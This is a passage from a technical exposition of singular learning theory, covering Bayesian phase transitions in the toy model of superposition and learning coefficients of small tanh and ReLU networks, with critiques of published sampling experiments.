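A polygon with that many corners is not necessarily a good solution. The 12-gon has arrows of length 1.033 and biases of −0.467, and its loss with 12 features is 0.196. A heptagon that represents only seven of the 12 features has a lower loss, 0.187, and far fewer constrained directions. The heptagon is the best standard polygon with up to eight corners whenever there are at least seven features, because its worth of 5.251 does not depend on c.

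### Other data, other shapes

The best lengths and biases depend on the data distribution. Neubauer and Assis trained the model with six features and two hidden dimensions on inputs whose entries were 0 or 1. In the sparse limit, they describe the best solution as a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1. When a feature has the value 1, its own output is 2 − 1 = 1 and each neighbour's is 1 − 1 = 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. The classification by Chen and colleagues does not include this hexagon.

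With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same hexagon has a loss of 0.083, well above 0.048, and raising its biases lowers the loss, so it is not a missing phase of the model studied by Chen and colleagues. The polygon with the lowest loss also changed with sparsity. It was a square at a sparsity of 0.811, a pentagon at 0.938, and a hexagon from 0.964 to 1.

Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained much larger versions, with 10,000 features of which about 50 are active at a time. They describe the arrows statistically, as nearly random directions, instead of as polygons. Some of the small model's behaviour remains. Below a critical width, the trained network represents some features and gives the others almost no length, even though all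 features are equally common and important. As the width grows, the represented fraction rises continuously to one, without jumps between shapes. They find that the critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor.

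## From pentagon to hexagon as the sample grows

With six features and two hidden dimensions, the hexagon has the lowest loss of the known solutions, so the posterior should favor it once the sample is large enough. In smaller samples the posterior should favor the pentagon, because it ignores one feature and is simpler. Chen and colleagues calculated the sample size at which the favored solution changes, then sampled the posterior to check. Both methods gave a little over 600 observations, but the agreement is less convincing than it looks because the calculation and the printed likelihood differ by a factor of two.

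### Solving for the critical sample size

The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a learning coefficient λ of 7. The hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a λ of 8.5. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon changes the loss by ΔL = −0.02055 and the learning coefficient by Δλ = 1.5.

The remaining quantity is Δc, the difference in the constant terms. Chen and colleagues approximate it by the prior alone. Their prior is a standard normal distribution on each of the 18 parameters, so minus the logarithm of its density at a solution is half the sum of the squared weights and biases, plus a number that is the same everywhere. For the hexagon, which has six arrows of length 1.321 and six biases of −0.618, this is 6.38. For the pentagon it is 3.62, because its arrows are shorter and its sixth feature can stay near zero. The difference is Δc = 2.75, and the two free energies are equal when

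0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

At n = 601 the left side is 12.35 and the right side is 9.60 + 2.75 = 12.35.

Without the prior term, the equation gives n = 445, so the prior delays the transition by 156 observations, or about a third. Chen and colleagues expect the constants to matter roughly ten times less than the learning coefficients, because the equation divides the constants by log n. Here the constant contributes 2.75/6.4 = 0.43, more than a quarter as much as Δλ = 1.5.

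The next table shows the solutions' posterior shares, calculated from the same numbers. It includes the 5⁺-gon, the variant of the pentagon whose unused feature has a small positive bias, but leaves out the squares because their shares are negligible at these sample sizes under the formula.

| n | Pentagon | 5⁺-gon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 97% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 500 | 86% | 0.2% | 14% |
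| 600 | 50% | 0.2% | 49% |
| 700 | 14% | 0.1% | 86% |
| 800 | 2.5% | 0.03% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.002% | 99.9% |

The 5⁺-gon never dominates the posterior. Its loss is 0.00694 below the pentagon's, but its λ is 1.5 higher and the prior barely distinguishes them, so it overtakes the pentagon only at n ≈ 1,594. By then the hexagon is favoured over the pentagon by more than a hundred million to one. Only the prior favours the 5⁺-gon over the hexagon, and that advantage is outweighed after about 200 observations.

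### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), an MCMC method that uses the slope of the log posterior to make long moves and stops each move when it starts to turn back. They generated ten datasets for each sample size. On each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 steps of each chain, and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which left 3,000 parameter settings per dataset.

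Each setting was assigned to a phase by the number of corners on the convex hull of its six arrows (the smallest convex shape containing all the arrow tips) and the number of positive biases. Five corners and no positive bias count as a pentagon, and five corners with one positive bias as a 5⁺-gon. The rule also labels lopsided shapes that are far from regular polygons. Cook (2025), in *Phase transitions in Stochastic Gradient Descent, from a High-dimensional Data Visualisation Perspective*, shows how many such shapes there are by projecting the six feature axes onto random planes. The hull can have three to six corners, usually at irregular positions.

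As a check, Chen and colleagues mapped the samples with t-SNE, which places similar points close together in two dimensions, using a measure of similarity that ignored rotations and relabelling of the features. They then looked at individual samples from each cluster. At n = 1,000, the largest cluster consisted of hexagons with biases near the optimal value. A smaller one consisted of pentagons, some of which had a short sixth arrow with a large negative bias, as the theory allows. Maps at n = 500 and n = 700 confirmed that the leading solution changes from the pentagon to the hexagon. Judging by the sampled shares, the change happens between n = 600 and n = 700.

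### How wide the change is

By the formula, the odds go from ten to one for the pentagon at n ≈ 471 to ten to one for the hexagon at n ≈ 727, a range of 256 observations, or 43 per cent of the critical sample size. The lead changes between n = 600 and n = 700, but the transition is wider than that interval.

The sampled transition appears wider than the predicted one. At n = 1,000, the formula predicts about two pentagons and no 5⁺-gons among the 3,000 samples from one dataset. Chen and colleagues instead found a visible cluster of pentagons and a few 5⁺-gons, and their chains moved between the hexagon and these less common phases.

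Part of the difference comes from sampling noise, which the formula omits because it uses the population loss. If a pentagon ignores one feature, each observation of that feature greatly lowers its likelihood relative to the hexagon, and every other observation raises it slightly. The log-likelihood difference therefore varies between datasets, with a standard deviation of about 0.17√n if the loss is the plain squared error. At n = 600 that is 4.2, enough to move the crossing by more than 200 observations, so averaging over ten datasets makes the change look more gradual.

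### A missing factor of one half

The L in Chen and colleagues' free energy formula leaves out the factor of one half that appears in their printed likelihood. They say they drop terms that do not depend on the parameters, which justifies removing an added constant but not a factor that multiplies the loss.

| Loss used in the formula | With the prior term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 601 | 445 |
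| Half the squared error, as in the printed likelihood | 1,317 | 1,010 |

The description of the sampling experiment refers to the printed likelihood, which includes the factor of one half. If the sampler's code also included that factor, the hexagon took over at about half the sample size that the corrected formula gives. If the code left it out, theory and experiment agree almost exactly.

Cook's article, written after a talk by Susan Wei, one of the paper's co-authors, includes a data generator in R that adds Gaussian noise to the target outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the examples. The printed model has no such step. A likelihood with noise that small would multiply the squared error by 200 and put the transition at a handful of observations, so the sampler cannot have used it. The code may have used either of the other two likelihoods, and the position of the sampled transition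 is a clue to which.

### Constants beyond the prior

The constant terms depend on the volume of good parameters around each polygon as well as on the prior density. Because the pentagon and the hexagon have known shapes, we can estimate these volumes by treating the loss as quadratic in the constrained directions and integrating. This gives a fuller version of Δc, written here as contributions to the log-odds in favour of the hexagon.

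| Contribution | Log-odds for the hexagon |
|---|---|
| Prior density at the two polygons | −2.75 |
| Width of the three directions that only the hexagon constrains | +3.30 |
| Curvature, length of the rotation curve, number of copies | −0.03 |
| Limits on the pentagon's unused feature | about +2.8 |

The second line arises because the loss averages over six features and so rises slowly. A typical constrained direction has a width of about 3/√n in units of the prior's standard deviation, instead of the 1/√n used in the simple formula. Three such directions contribute 3 log 3 = 3.30.

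The last line is a correction for the pentagon's sixth feature, which is not free. Its arrow must be short and its bias negative, or it disturbs the other outputs. With squared-error loss and n of about 300, a rough numerical integration over the feature's three parameters shows that the permitted region holds only about 6 per cent of their prior, and −ln 0.06 ≈ 2.8.

Including the omitted constants changes the correction from −2.75 to +3.3. With the population loss, the two polygons then have equal free energy at about n = 240 if the loss is the squared error, and at about n = 480 if it is half the squared error.

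Sampling noise raises both figures. There are six kinds of pentagon, one for each feature that can be left out. In any dataset, one feature happens to appear less often or with smaller values than the rest, and the pentagon that omits it has a lower loss than average. The pentagon's posterior probability is the sum over all six kinds, so this one raises the total. When the loss is half the squared error, the effect typically adds about 1.4 to the pentagon's log-odds at n = 600, and the crossing moves to between 600 and 700. When the loss is the full squared error, it adds about 2.8 at n = 400, and the crossing moves to about 400.

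The sampled transition therefore fits the printed likelihood, with its factor of one half, better than it fits the likelihood behind the formula. On this reading, the predicted value of 601 is right because two errors nearly cancel, with the missing factor making the predicted transition too early and the missing constants making it too late.

The cluster of pentagons at n = 1,000 supports the same conclusion. With the fuller constants and the one half, the pentagons typically have several per cent of the posterior at that sample size, compared with about 0.01 per cent without the one half.

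This calculation is approximate because the loss is not exactly quadratic at these sample sizes, especially in the direction that changes all of the hexagon's lengths and biases together. An error of one unit in the log-odds would move the first crossing by about 140 observations and the second by about 70. Bringing the squared-error version up to the sampled transition would take an error of more than three units. Only checking the likelihood in the sampling code could settle the matter.

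### Four and five features

With four features, the square reconstructs every input perfectly, and Chen and colleagues predict that it leads the posterior at every sample size, which matches their samples. But their argument, that the square has zero loss and a triangle does not, guarantees only that the square leads once n is large enough. A solution with higher loss can still lead in small samples if its λ is low enough. A square with two dead corners has a loss of 1/6 and a λ of 2, against zero and 5.5 for the full square. Under the formula with the prior term, it leads until n is about 100. The classification for four features would not always detect such a solution, because it counts only the corners of the convex hull, and the arrow of a dead corner can still be one of them.

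With five features, the posterior should move from the square to the pentagon as the sample grows. The loss falls from 0.06667 to 0.01583, and the prior term is 1.62. The square's learning coefficient is uncertain. Chen and colleagues list four candidate values, and counting the constrained directions gives a fifth, 6.5.

| λ of the square | Δλ | Predicted n for square to pentagon |
|---|---|---|
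| 4 | 3 | 383 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 315 |
| 5 | 2 | 249 |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 186 |
| 6.5 (by counting) | 0.5 | 74 |

All of these values imply a transition, and Chen and colleagues found one in their samples. Because the predicted critical sample sizes span a fivefold range, the experiment tests the order of the two phases much more than the critical sample size. The missing constants and the factor of one half would widen the range further.

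The square variant with one positive bias is a sharper test. It has a lower loss than the plain square, but with Chen and colleagues' coefficients it would overtake the square only near n = 650, long after the pentagon has come to dominate the posterior. They predicted that the variant would never dominate, and it never did. The counted coefficients give the same prediction, because they assign the variant the same λ as the pentagon, and its loss is much higher.

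The uncertainty about the square also affects the six-feature case at small n. For the step from the square with one positive bias to the pentagon, Chen and colleagues take Δλ = 2 and get a critical sample size of about 380, or 327 without the prior term. Their sampling estimate of the square's λ would make Δλ 1.24 and the critical size about 237. The counted value of λ rules out a transition from the square to the pentagon at any sample size where the formula is meaningful.

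### Where the sampling stops being reliable

Chen and colleagues trust their classification above n = 400 but caution against drawing strong conclusions from the sampled shares between 100 and 400. The posterior is more spread out in small samples, so many parameter settings lie near the border between two regions or resemble no known polygon. Squares with dead corners also begin to make up a noticeable share of the samples, and there may be other, unclassified high-loss solutions.

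The counted coefficients suggest a possible complete sequence for six features. With the squared error and the prior term included, the formula first favours a network that outputs zero for everything. At about n = 90 it switches to a square with two dead corners, which represents two features. The solution with one live corner ties with these two at that point but is never favoured over both. The formula switches to the pentagon at about n = 190. These sample sizes are too small for the formula to be accurate, particularly since the constants beyond the prior accounted for six units of log-odds in the step from pentagon to hexagon.

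At large n the classification still works, but the sampler fails. Chen and colleagues tracked the loss and phase of every sample in each chain. At n = 300 and n = 1,000, all six chains visited the same phases, as they should. At n = 4,000, one chain stayed in a very narrow band of loss for many steps. Most chains started in the region of the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, and only one of these found the hexagon. The share of hexagons among the samples therefore depended mainly on how many chains had started in the hexagon's region.

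At n = 4,000 the hexagon clearly has the larger true share. The formula favours it over the 5⁺-gon by a factor of about 10²², and by more than ten billion even if the loss is halved. The chains get stuck because the barriers between solutions grow in proportion to n. One way out of the 5⁺-gon is to return to the ordinary pentagon, which raises the loss by 0.00694 per observation. With the full squared error, this lowers the log posterior by about 7 at n = 1,000 and by about 28 at n = 4,000. A chain therefore makes this move fairly often at n = 1,000 but almost never at n = 4,000.

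### Gradient descent and later tests

Gradient descent visits the same polygons but has not been seen to make the step from pentagon to hexagon. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 observations, starting either close to a square or from posterior samples drawn at n = 100. The loss stayed for long stretches at the values of the known polygons and dropped suddenly between them, for example from a square with one positive bias to a pentagon and then to a 5⁺-gon. The last drop happens at a sample size where the formula still gives the pentagon 30 times the posterior mass of the 5⁺-gon. Training can make this drop because it follows the slope of the loss and no barrier separates the two solutions, whereas reaching the hexagon probably requires crossing one. Chen and colleagues suggest that training might make the step to the hexagon with low probability. They also propose that every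 transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, though a Bayesian transition may not appear in training.

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy can predict how long a transition takes in training. The idea comes from the Arrhenius equation in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the height of the energy barrier between two states. He trained 60 toy models for 4,500 iterations each, marked a transition wherever the loss fell by at least a tenth of its total drop, and plotted the logarithm of the time between transitions against the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped upwards with one method of detecting transitions and downwards with a simpler one, and he called the result inconclusive. He measured the difference in free energy between the states, not the height of the barrier, and lists estimating the barriers as future work.

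Neubauer and Assis report reproducing the original results and then training 4,000 networks on less sparse data, at ten levels of sparsity. Half started from a hexagon and half from a square with random noise. Even at the highest sparsities, runs that started from a square seldom reached the hexagon. Many ended with dead features, which cannot recover because their output is always zero. A few additional runs suggested that more would have reached the hexagon with a step size ten times larger, as expected if a barrier separates the two configurations.

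Their binary inputs change the Bayesian prediction. Suppose exactly one feature is active and its value is always 1. A hexagon then reconstructs every input perfectly if each arrow's squared length plus its bias equals 1 and every arrow is at least √2 long. Only six equations constrain the 18 parameters, so λ is 3, not 8.5. A pentagon that ignores one feature has a λ of 2.5 and a loss of 1/6. By the formula with the prior term, the hexagon is favoured after about 40 observations, or 85 if half the squared error is used. The hexagon that Neubauer and Assis used, with arrows of length exactly √2, is on the edge of this region of perfect solutions. Zhongtian Chen told them that the original classification left it out because the loss is not analytic there. No one has yet sampled the posterior for such data to check whether the hexagon takes over within the first hundred observations.

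## Hidden units in small tanh networks

The toy model of superposition has too few hidden dimensions for its data. A network can also have more hidden units than it needs, and the simplest nonlinear examples have one input and one output:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) + ⋯ + a_H tanh(b_H x)

Each hidden unit multiplies the input by an input weight b, applies tanh, and multiplies the result by an output weight a. Tanh is nearly linear for small arguments and levels off at −1 and 1. The data are y = f(x) + noise, where the inputs x are standard normal and the noise is Gaussian with variance one.

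### How a unit becomes redundant

A unit adds nothing new to the function in any of these cases:

- Its output weight is zero, which leaves its input weight free.
- Its input weight is zero, which leaves its output weight free.
- Its input weight equals that of another unit, up to sign. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the two units then act as one, and the data determine only the sum or difference of their output weights.

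There are no other cases, because tanh functions with different positive input weights are linearly independent. The cases can combine, for example when two copies have opposite output weights and cancel.

If the true function is f = 0 and the network has one unit, the excess loss is ½a² E[tanh²(bx)]. Near b = 0 this is ½a²b², the product loss from the earlier examples, so λ = 1/2 with multiplicity two. Watanabe and Amari obtain the same λ for any single unit that outputs zero when its input weights are zero. With N input weights, the output weight contributes the ratio 1/2 and the input weights together contribute N/2. These ratios are equal only when N = 1, so the multiplicity is one when the unit has two or more inputs.

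With standard normal priors on both weights, integrating the population loss numerically gives odds of about 8 to 1 against the redundant unit at n = 1,000. Counting parameters would give 1,000 to 1. The numerical result falls between the 32 to 1 given by the λ log n term alone and the 4.6 to 1 given by adding the log log n term.

### What further units cost

Aoyagi derived the exact learning coefficient for any number of units when there is one input. For one output and a true function of zero, her formula reduces to

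λ = (H + k² + k) / (4k + 2)

where k is the whole-number part of √H. The multiplicity is two if H is a perfect square and one otherwise. Her theorem also covers true functions that need hidden units, and the table includes the case of one.

| Units H | Half the parameter count | λ, truth zero | λ, truth with one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 5/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5/6 | 3/2 |
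| 4 | 4 | 1 | 5/3 |
| 9 | 9 | 3/2 | 19/8 |
| 10 | 10 | 11/7 | 5/2 |

When the true function is zero and the number of hidden units H is a perfect square, λ = √H/2. A network with 100 hidden units therefore has λ = 5, while half its parameter count is 100.

The reason is that small input weights make most of the constraints disappear. Expanding tanh in powers of x gives

f(x) = (Σ ab) x − ⅓ (Σ ab³) x³ + (2/15)(Σ ab⁵) x⁵ − ⋯

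where each sum runs over the units. For the excess loss to be below ε, each sum must be smaller than about δ = √ε. Suppose there are two units, with input weights of size δ^(1/3). The cubic sum is then about δ without any adjustment of the output weights, and the higher sums are smaller still. Only the linear sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ remains to be controlled, which restricts one combination of output weights to a range of about δ^(2/3). The two small input weights take up a prior share of δ^(2/3) as well, so the total is δ^(4/3) = ε^(2/3), which gives λ = 2/3. In this region both units work in the straight part of tanh, and their contributions cancel.

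With more units, it is better to let the cubic sum matter and suppress only the higher ones. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) describes this trade-off in terms of a budget equal to the number of redundant input weights. Each term of the expansion uses up an amount equal to its power of x, so the tanh terms use 1, 3, 5 and so on. The number of terms the budget covers, taken in increasing order and with fractions allowed, is 2λ. A budget of 4 covers the first two terms, so λ = 1. A budget of 2 covers the first term and a third of the second, so 2λ = 4/3. Every further unit adds one to the budget, so the second to fourth units each add 1/6 to λ, and the fifth to ninth each add 1/10 because the next term uses 5 instead of 3.

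When H is large, the formula is accurate only for very large samples. With two or three units, the typical input weight in the dominant region shrinks like n^(−1/6), which is about 0.3 at n = 1,000 and 0.1 at a million. With 100 units the exponent is only about 1/40, so the input weights would still be around 0.7 at a million observations. The higher powers of x still matter at weights that large, so λ = 5 is of little use for estimating the free energy of such a network on any realistic dataset.

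Kurumadani's rule agrees with the exact values for tanh with one input, but in general it gives only an upper bound. For linear networks with equal widths d and a true matrix of zero, it gives d²/2, while the exact value is about 3d²/8. For tanh, a second input raises the bound because the expansion then has two linear terms and four cubic ones. With four redundant units the bound is 2, compared with the exact value of 1 for one input. Swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)), also has a higher bound than tanh. Its expansion has a quadratic term, so the second term has degree 2 instead of 3, and the bound for two redundant units with one input is 3/4 instead of 2/3.

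### Copies are cheaper than silent units

If the true network has one hidden unit, making the first redundant unit a copy of it raises λ by only 1/4, from 1 to 5/4. Giving the redundant unit zero weights would raise λ by 1/2, so the posterior should eventually favour a copy. Once two units with nearly the same input weight match the true unit's total output weight and average input weight, the data constrain only the difference between their input weights, which changes the function in proportion to its square. For copies in general, the terms that remain are of order 2, 3, 4 and so on in the differences between input weights.

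A redundant Gaussian component also raises the learning coefficient by 1/4, and for the same reason. Aoyagi showed that mixtures and tanh networks have the same type of singularity. But a network's output weights can have either sign, so its units can cancel in ways that the components of a real mixture cannot, and the third redundant unit adds only 1/6.

Kurumadani finds that, for tanh with one output, copies have a complexity penalty no larger than that of silent units for up to nine redundant units, and the two are equal at nine. Beyond nine, silent units have the smaller penalty. The limit is four for tanh with two outputs and 17 for swish with one output.

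Ignoring constants, the odds against the first redundant copy are therefore the same as those against a redundant Gaussian component.

### When the first unit pays for itself

Suppose the truth is 0.3 tanh(x). A model without hidden units predicts zero everywhere, and its excess loss is

½ × 0.3² × E[tanh²(x)] = 0.045 × 0.394 = 0.0177

per observation. It has no parameters, so λ = 0. The one-unit model contains the truth and has λ = 1. Without constants, the free energies cross where n / log n = 1/0.0177, or n ≈ 326.

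The integral is again easy to compute numerically because, for a fixed input weight, the loss is quadratic in the output weight. The odds below use the population loss and standard normal priors on both weights.

| n | Odds for the unit, simple rule | Odds for the unit, numerical integral |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 17 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 150 | 1 to 10 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 326 | even | 29 to 1 |

The odds between the two models are even at about n = 90, less than a third of the sample size that the simple rule gives. This crossover point varies considerably between datasets. At n = 90 the log-likelihood ratio between the two functions has a standard deviation of 1.8, so a dataset one standard deviation from the average shifts the odds by a factor of six.

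The rule predicts the transition too late because λ = 1 assumes that the data determine both weights, and at this stage they determine only one combination. The straight line 0.18x fits 0.3 tanh(x) almost perfectly over the range of standard normal inputs. Its excess loss is 0.0012, about a fourteenth of the loss from predicting zero. After a few hundred observations, the data show that y rises with x, but not that the curve flattens. A small input weight with a large output weight then fits nearly as well as the true pair, and the posterior spreads along a curve on which the product ab is roughly constant. The relevant learning coefficient is 1/2, and with that value the simple rule gives n ≈ 139. The remaining difference comes from the constants.

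Detecting the curvature takes much more data. A model y = cx has λ = 1/2, and the tanh unit overtakes it where n / log n = 0.5/0.0012, at about n = 3,300. A statistician with both models would therefore expect to move from no effect to a straight line to a tanh unit as n grows, with the last step at a sample size more than ten times that of the first.

### The same unit inside a larger network

A network with a fixed number of units has no separate region for the solution f = 0. With one unit, the loss falls as the weights a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if their signs differ, so a = b = 0 is a saddle, like the low-rank solutions of a linear network. The posterior moves away from zero in a crossover that depends on the size of the effect in standard errors, 0.19√n, which reaches one at about 30 observations and three at about 250.

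The one-unit network has two separate wells, at (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, −1), which give the same function. The barrier between them is the loss at the origin, 0.0177 per observation. Adding a second unit removes this barrier. The second unit can gradually replace the first, the first unit's input weight can change sign while its output weight is zero, and the first unit can then replace the second, all without raising the loss.

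A two-unit network has λ = 2/3 if the true function is zero and λ = 5/4 if the true network has one unit. Treating these values as the coefficients of two phases gives a transition at n ≈ 169, which is only a heuristic estimate, as in the linear network.

### Counting peaks in a spectrum

Simulations have counted hidden units in radial-basis networks, which are closely related to tanh networks but add up bumps instead of S-shaped curves. Physicists fit the same model to spectra, where each bump is a peak with a height, a position and a width. Tokuda, Nagata and Okada (2020), in *Emergent limits of an indirect measurement from phase transitions of inference*, computed the free energy for different numbers of peaks as the noise level varied. Lower noise multiplies every difference in loss, so it acts like a larger sample.

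When the true function had one peak, the model with the lowest free energy had no peaks at high noise and one peak at low noise. When it had two strongly overlapping peaks, the preferred number went from zero to one to two as the noise fell. An effective learning coefficient, measured through the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, went from about 0 to 1.5 for the one-peak model, which is half its parameter count of three. For the two-peak model, the coefficient was about 1.5 at intermediate noise, where a single peak explained the data, and 3 once both peaks could be resolved.

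The coefficient of 1.5 at intermediate noise implies that the second peak added almost nothing to the coefficient while it was redundant. The paper lists three ways a peak can be redundant: the two peaks can coincide and share their height, one can have height zero, or one can be so narrow or so far away that it is invisible at every measurement point. An invisible peak would explain the low coefficient, because its height, position and width can all vary without affecting the fit. A tanh unit with one input cannot be invisible in this way, because it changes the output whenever its two weights are both nonzero.

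Tokuda and colleagues also distinguish between choosing the number of peaks and estimating the peaks inside one model. The number is chosen by comparing the free energies of separate models, while the posterior variance describes how one model's parameters settle. These two measures can disagree. If the peaks are far apart, the two-peak model's variance has only one maximum, because the peaks can be resolved as soon as they can be detected. But there is still a range of noise levels at which the one-peak model has the lowest free energy. In that range the one-peak posterior is far from Gaussian, so the preferred model's parameters have not yet settled on a definite peak.

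The preferred number of peaks also depends on the assumed noise level. *Simultaneous Estimation of Noise Variance and Number of Peaks* fits synthetic spectra with three true peaks using exchange Monte Carlo, which runs chains at several temperatures and swaps their states to help them escape local minima. The results use the second half of 100,000 sweeps. The preferred number of peaks tended to rise as the assumed noise fell. Estimating the noise along with the number of peaks gave parameter estimates within two standard deviations of the true values.

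In the tanh example too, assuming half the true noise level multiplies every difference in log-likelihood by four, which moves the simple rule's crossing from 326 observations to about 57. It also multiplies the gain from fitting noise by four, so the statistician would add redundant units more often.

### Tempering a network with ten units

In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Sean Plummer sampled the posterior of a network with ten hidden units, using data generated by a second network. He raised the likelihood to a power β, which ranged from values so small that the posterior is close to the prior to values at which the likelihood dominates, and sampled each posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. He did the same for a Gaussian mixture and a low-rank regression.

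To count the active units, Plummer gives each one an amplitude s = |a||w|, the product of the sizes of its output and input weights, and defines

N_eff = (Σ s)² / Σ s²

N_eff equals ten if all units have the same amplitude and one if a single unit has all the amplitude. N_eff fell as β rose, and β times the variance of N_eff, which Plummer calls the susceptibility, had a pronounced peak at intermediate β. In the low-rank regression, the second singular value of the coefficient matrix similarly shrank towards zero. Plummer interprets the peaks as values of β where configurations with different numbers of active units, or different ranks, coexist.

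N_eff falls as β increases even if there is only one solution, so the curves do not establish a transition between solutions. At β near zero the posterior is close to the prior, which gives every unit a random amplitude. As the likelihood gains weight, the amplitudes that are not needed to fit the data shrink, and N_eff falls.

Ordinary linear regression shows the same pattern without any singularity. Take ten coefficients with standard normal priors, unrelated inputs of variance one and noise of variance one, and suppose one true coefficient is 1 and the others are 0. If s is the size of each coefficient, N_eff averages 6.7 under the prior and falls to 1 as nβ grows. The susceptibility also peaks at nβ of roughly 50 to 70, at about twice the value it later settles to. This posterior is a single Gaussian at every β, so there are no competing configurations. A histogram of N_eff at the peak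 would be a better test, because two phases would produce two humps.

The free energy formula also predicts that a typical transition goes in the opposite direction, since raising β acts like adding data and should favour more complex solutions. A fall in the number of active units could be a move to a less complex solution with equal loss, as when a mixture empties its spare components. But such moves are slow, and the prior's spread shrinks much faster.

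Another weakness of N_eff is that it can differ between networks that compute the same function. A unit with output weight 0.3 gives N_eff = 1, but replacing it with two copies of output weight 0.15 each gives N_eff = 2 without changing the predictions. Under Plummer's own framework, such quantities should depend only on the predictions. This matters in tanh networks because the large-sample posterior favours copies when there are few redundant units.

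Plummer describes the posterior in the mixture experiment as settling on one of two mirror-image solutions as β grows. If the components are exchangeable, the exact posterior gives both solutions equal mass at every β, so a sampler that stays in one of them has failed to mix.

Plummer calls the experiments illustrative rather than exhaustive, and the evidence for a phase transition consists of the shapes of the curves. Showing that a ten-unit network changes phase would require comparing the free energies of solutions with different numbers of distinct units, as Tokuda and colleagues did for different numbers of peaks.

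## Hidden units in small ReLU networks

A tanh unit with nonzero weights responds to every nonzero input. A ReLU unit can be off for every input in the data, which makes spare units cheaper. The networks in this section have two inputs and one output:

f(x) = c + q₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + ⋯ + q_H ReLU(w_H·x + b_H)

Each hidden unit has two input weights w, a bias b and an output weight q, so a network with H units has 4H + 1 parameters. A unit is active on one side of its boundary, the line w·x + b = 0, and inactive on the other.

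### Five ways to keep the same function

Several changes to the parameters leave the function as it was:

- Rescaling: multiply a unit's w and b by a positive number and divide its q by the same number.
- Permuting: exchange two units.
- Switching off: set a unit's output weight to zero, and the values of its w and b no longer matter.
- Merging: if two units share a boundary and are on at the same side, only their combined output matters, and they can split it in any proportion.
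- Reversing: replace w and b by −w and −b in a group of units whose weights qw sum to zero, and adjust c.

Reversal works because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Reversing a unit therefore changes the function by a linear term, and the linear terms of a balanced group sum to a constant.

Rescaling and permuting are always possible, while the other redundancies need special parameter values. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that networks with only these two redundancies form a dense set, and that reversal is the only class left beyond the immediate ones. One of his examples has three units with weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), biases −2, −1 and −1, and c = −6. Reversing all three units and setting c = −10 gives the same function. The example meets the conditions of an earlier lemma that ruled out everything but rescaling and permuting.

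*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not.

These classifications cover inputs from the whole plane. If all the data lie in a bounded region, a unit whose boundary misses that region can be off for every observation, which leaves all four of its parameters free. For inputs in the square [−1, 1]², a unit is off everywhere when b < −(|w₁| + |w₂|), where w₁ and w₂ here are its input weights. Under a standard normal prior, about 11 per cent of units meet this condition.

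### What a spare unit costs

Suppose the true function is 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1/3), which needs one hidden unit, and the model has two. The data determine the total slope of the active units (two components), their total offset and the constant c. These four constraints contribute 4/2 = 2 to the learning coefficient λ. The spare unit's contribution depends on how it is redundant.

| Spare unit | Local λ |
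|---|---|
| Off everywhere on the square | 2 |
| On somewhere, but with an output weight near zero | 5/2 |
| Merged with the needed unit | 8/3 |

If the boundaries of two merged ReLU units move a small distance δ apart, the function is wrong only in a strip whose width is proportional to δ, and the error there is also proportional to δ. The squared error is therefore of order δ³. The separation has two parameters, angle and position, and each contributes 1/3 to the learning coefficient. For a copied tanh unit, the loss is of order δ⁴, so each such parameter contributes only 1/4.

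As the sample size n grows, the posterior concentrates on networks whose spare unit is off. At n = 1,000 with noise variance 1, and ignoring constants, the posterior odds of the spare unit being off rather than merged with another are n^(2/3), or 100 to 1.

Carroll's simpler example does not show this preference. It has one input, no biases and output weights fixed at 1, so f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), and the truth is ReLU(x). Every pair of nonnegative weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 is optimal. Carroll suggests that the posterior is denser at each end of this line, where the valley is slightly wider. With a flat prior and Carroll's loss, the regions beyond the two ends together hold only about 5 per cent of the posterior mass at n = 1,000, and their share shrinks as n grows. The two units can merge without adjusting their boundaries, because both boundaries are fixed at zero.

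A ReLU unit that is off everywhere on the input square also creates a proper phase. If the unit's boundary lies well outside the square, small changes to its weights don't affect the network's output, so the best network of this kind is a local minimum, whereas the smaller solution in linear and tanh networks was a saddle.

However, no loss barrier surrounds this phase. The spare unit's output weight can go to zero, its boundary can then move onto the other unit's, and the two can then share the output, all without changing the loss. If the true network has two distinct units, the boundaries can then rotate apart while the loss falls. The posterior still concentrates in two separate regions because the merged networks along this path occupy so little volume.

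### Rotating two units into one

Carroll tested the preference for fewer units by sampling. The network had two hidden units and the truth was

ReLU(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − 1/3) + ReLU(−x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − 1/3)

At θ = 0 the two weight vectors point in opposite directions. They rotate towards each other as θ increases, and at θ = π/2 ≈ 1.571 both terms equal ReLU(x₂ − 1/3), so a single unit is enough. Carroll kept the sample size n fixed and changed the truth, so the transition happens as θ varies instead of n.

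The inputs were uniform on the square, and every parameter had a standard normal prior. At each angle, Carroll ran four trials of 20,000 samples with NUTS, the sampler Chen and colleagues also used, and averaged the trials.

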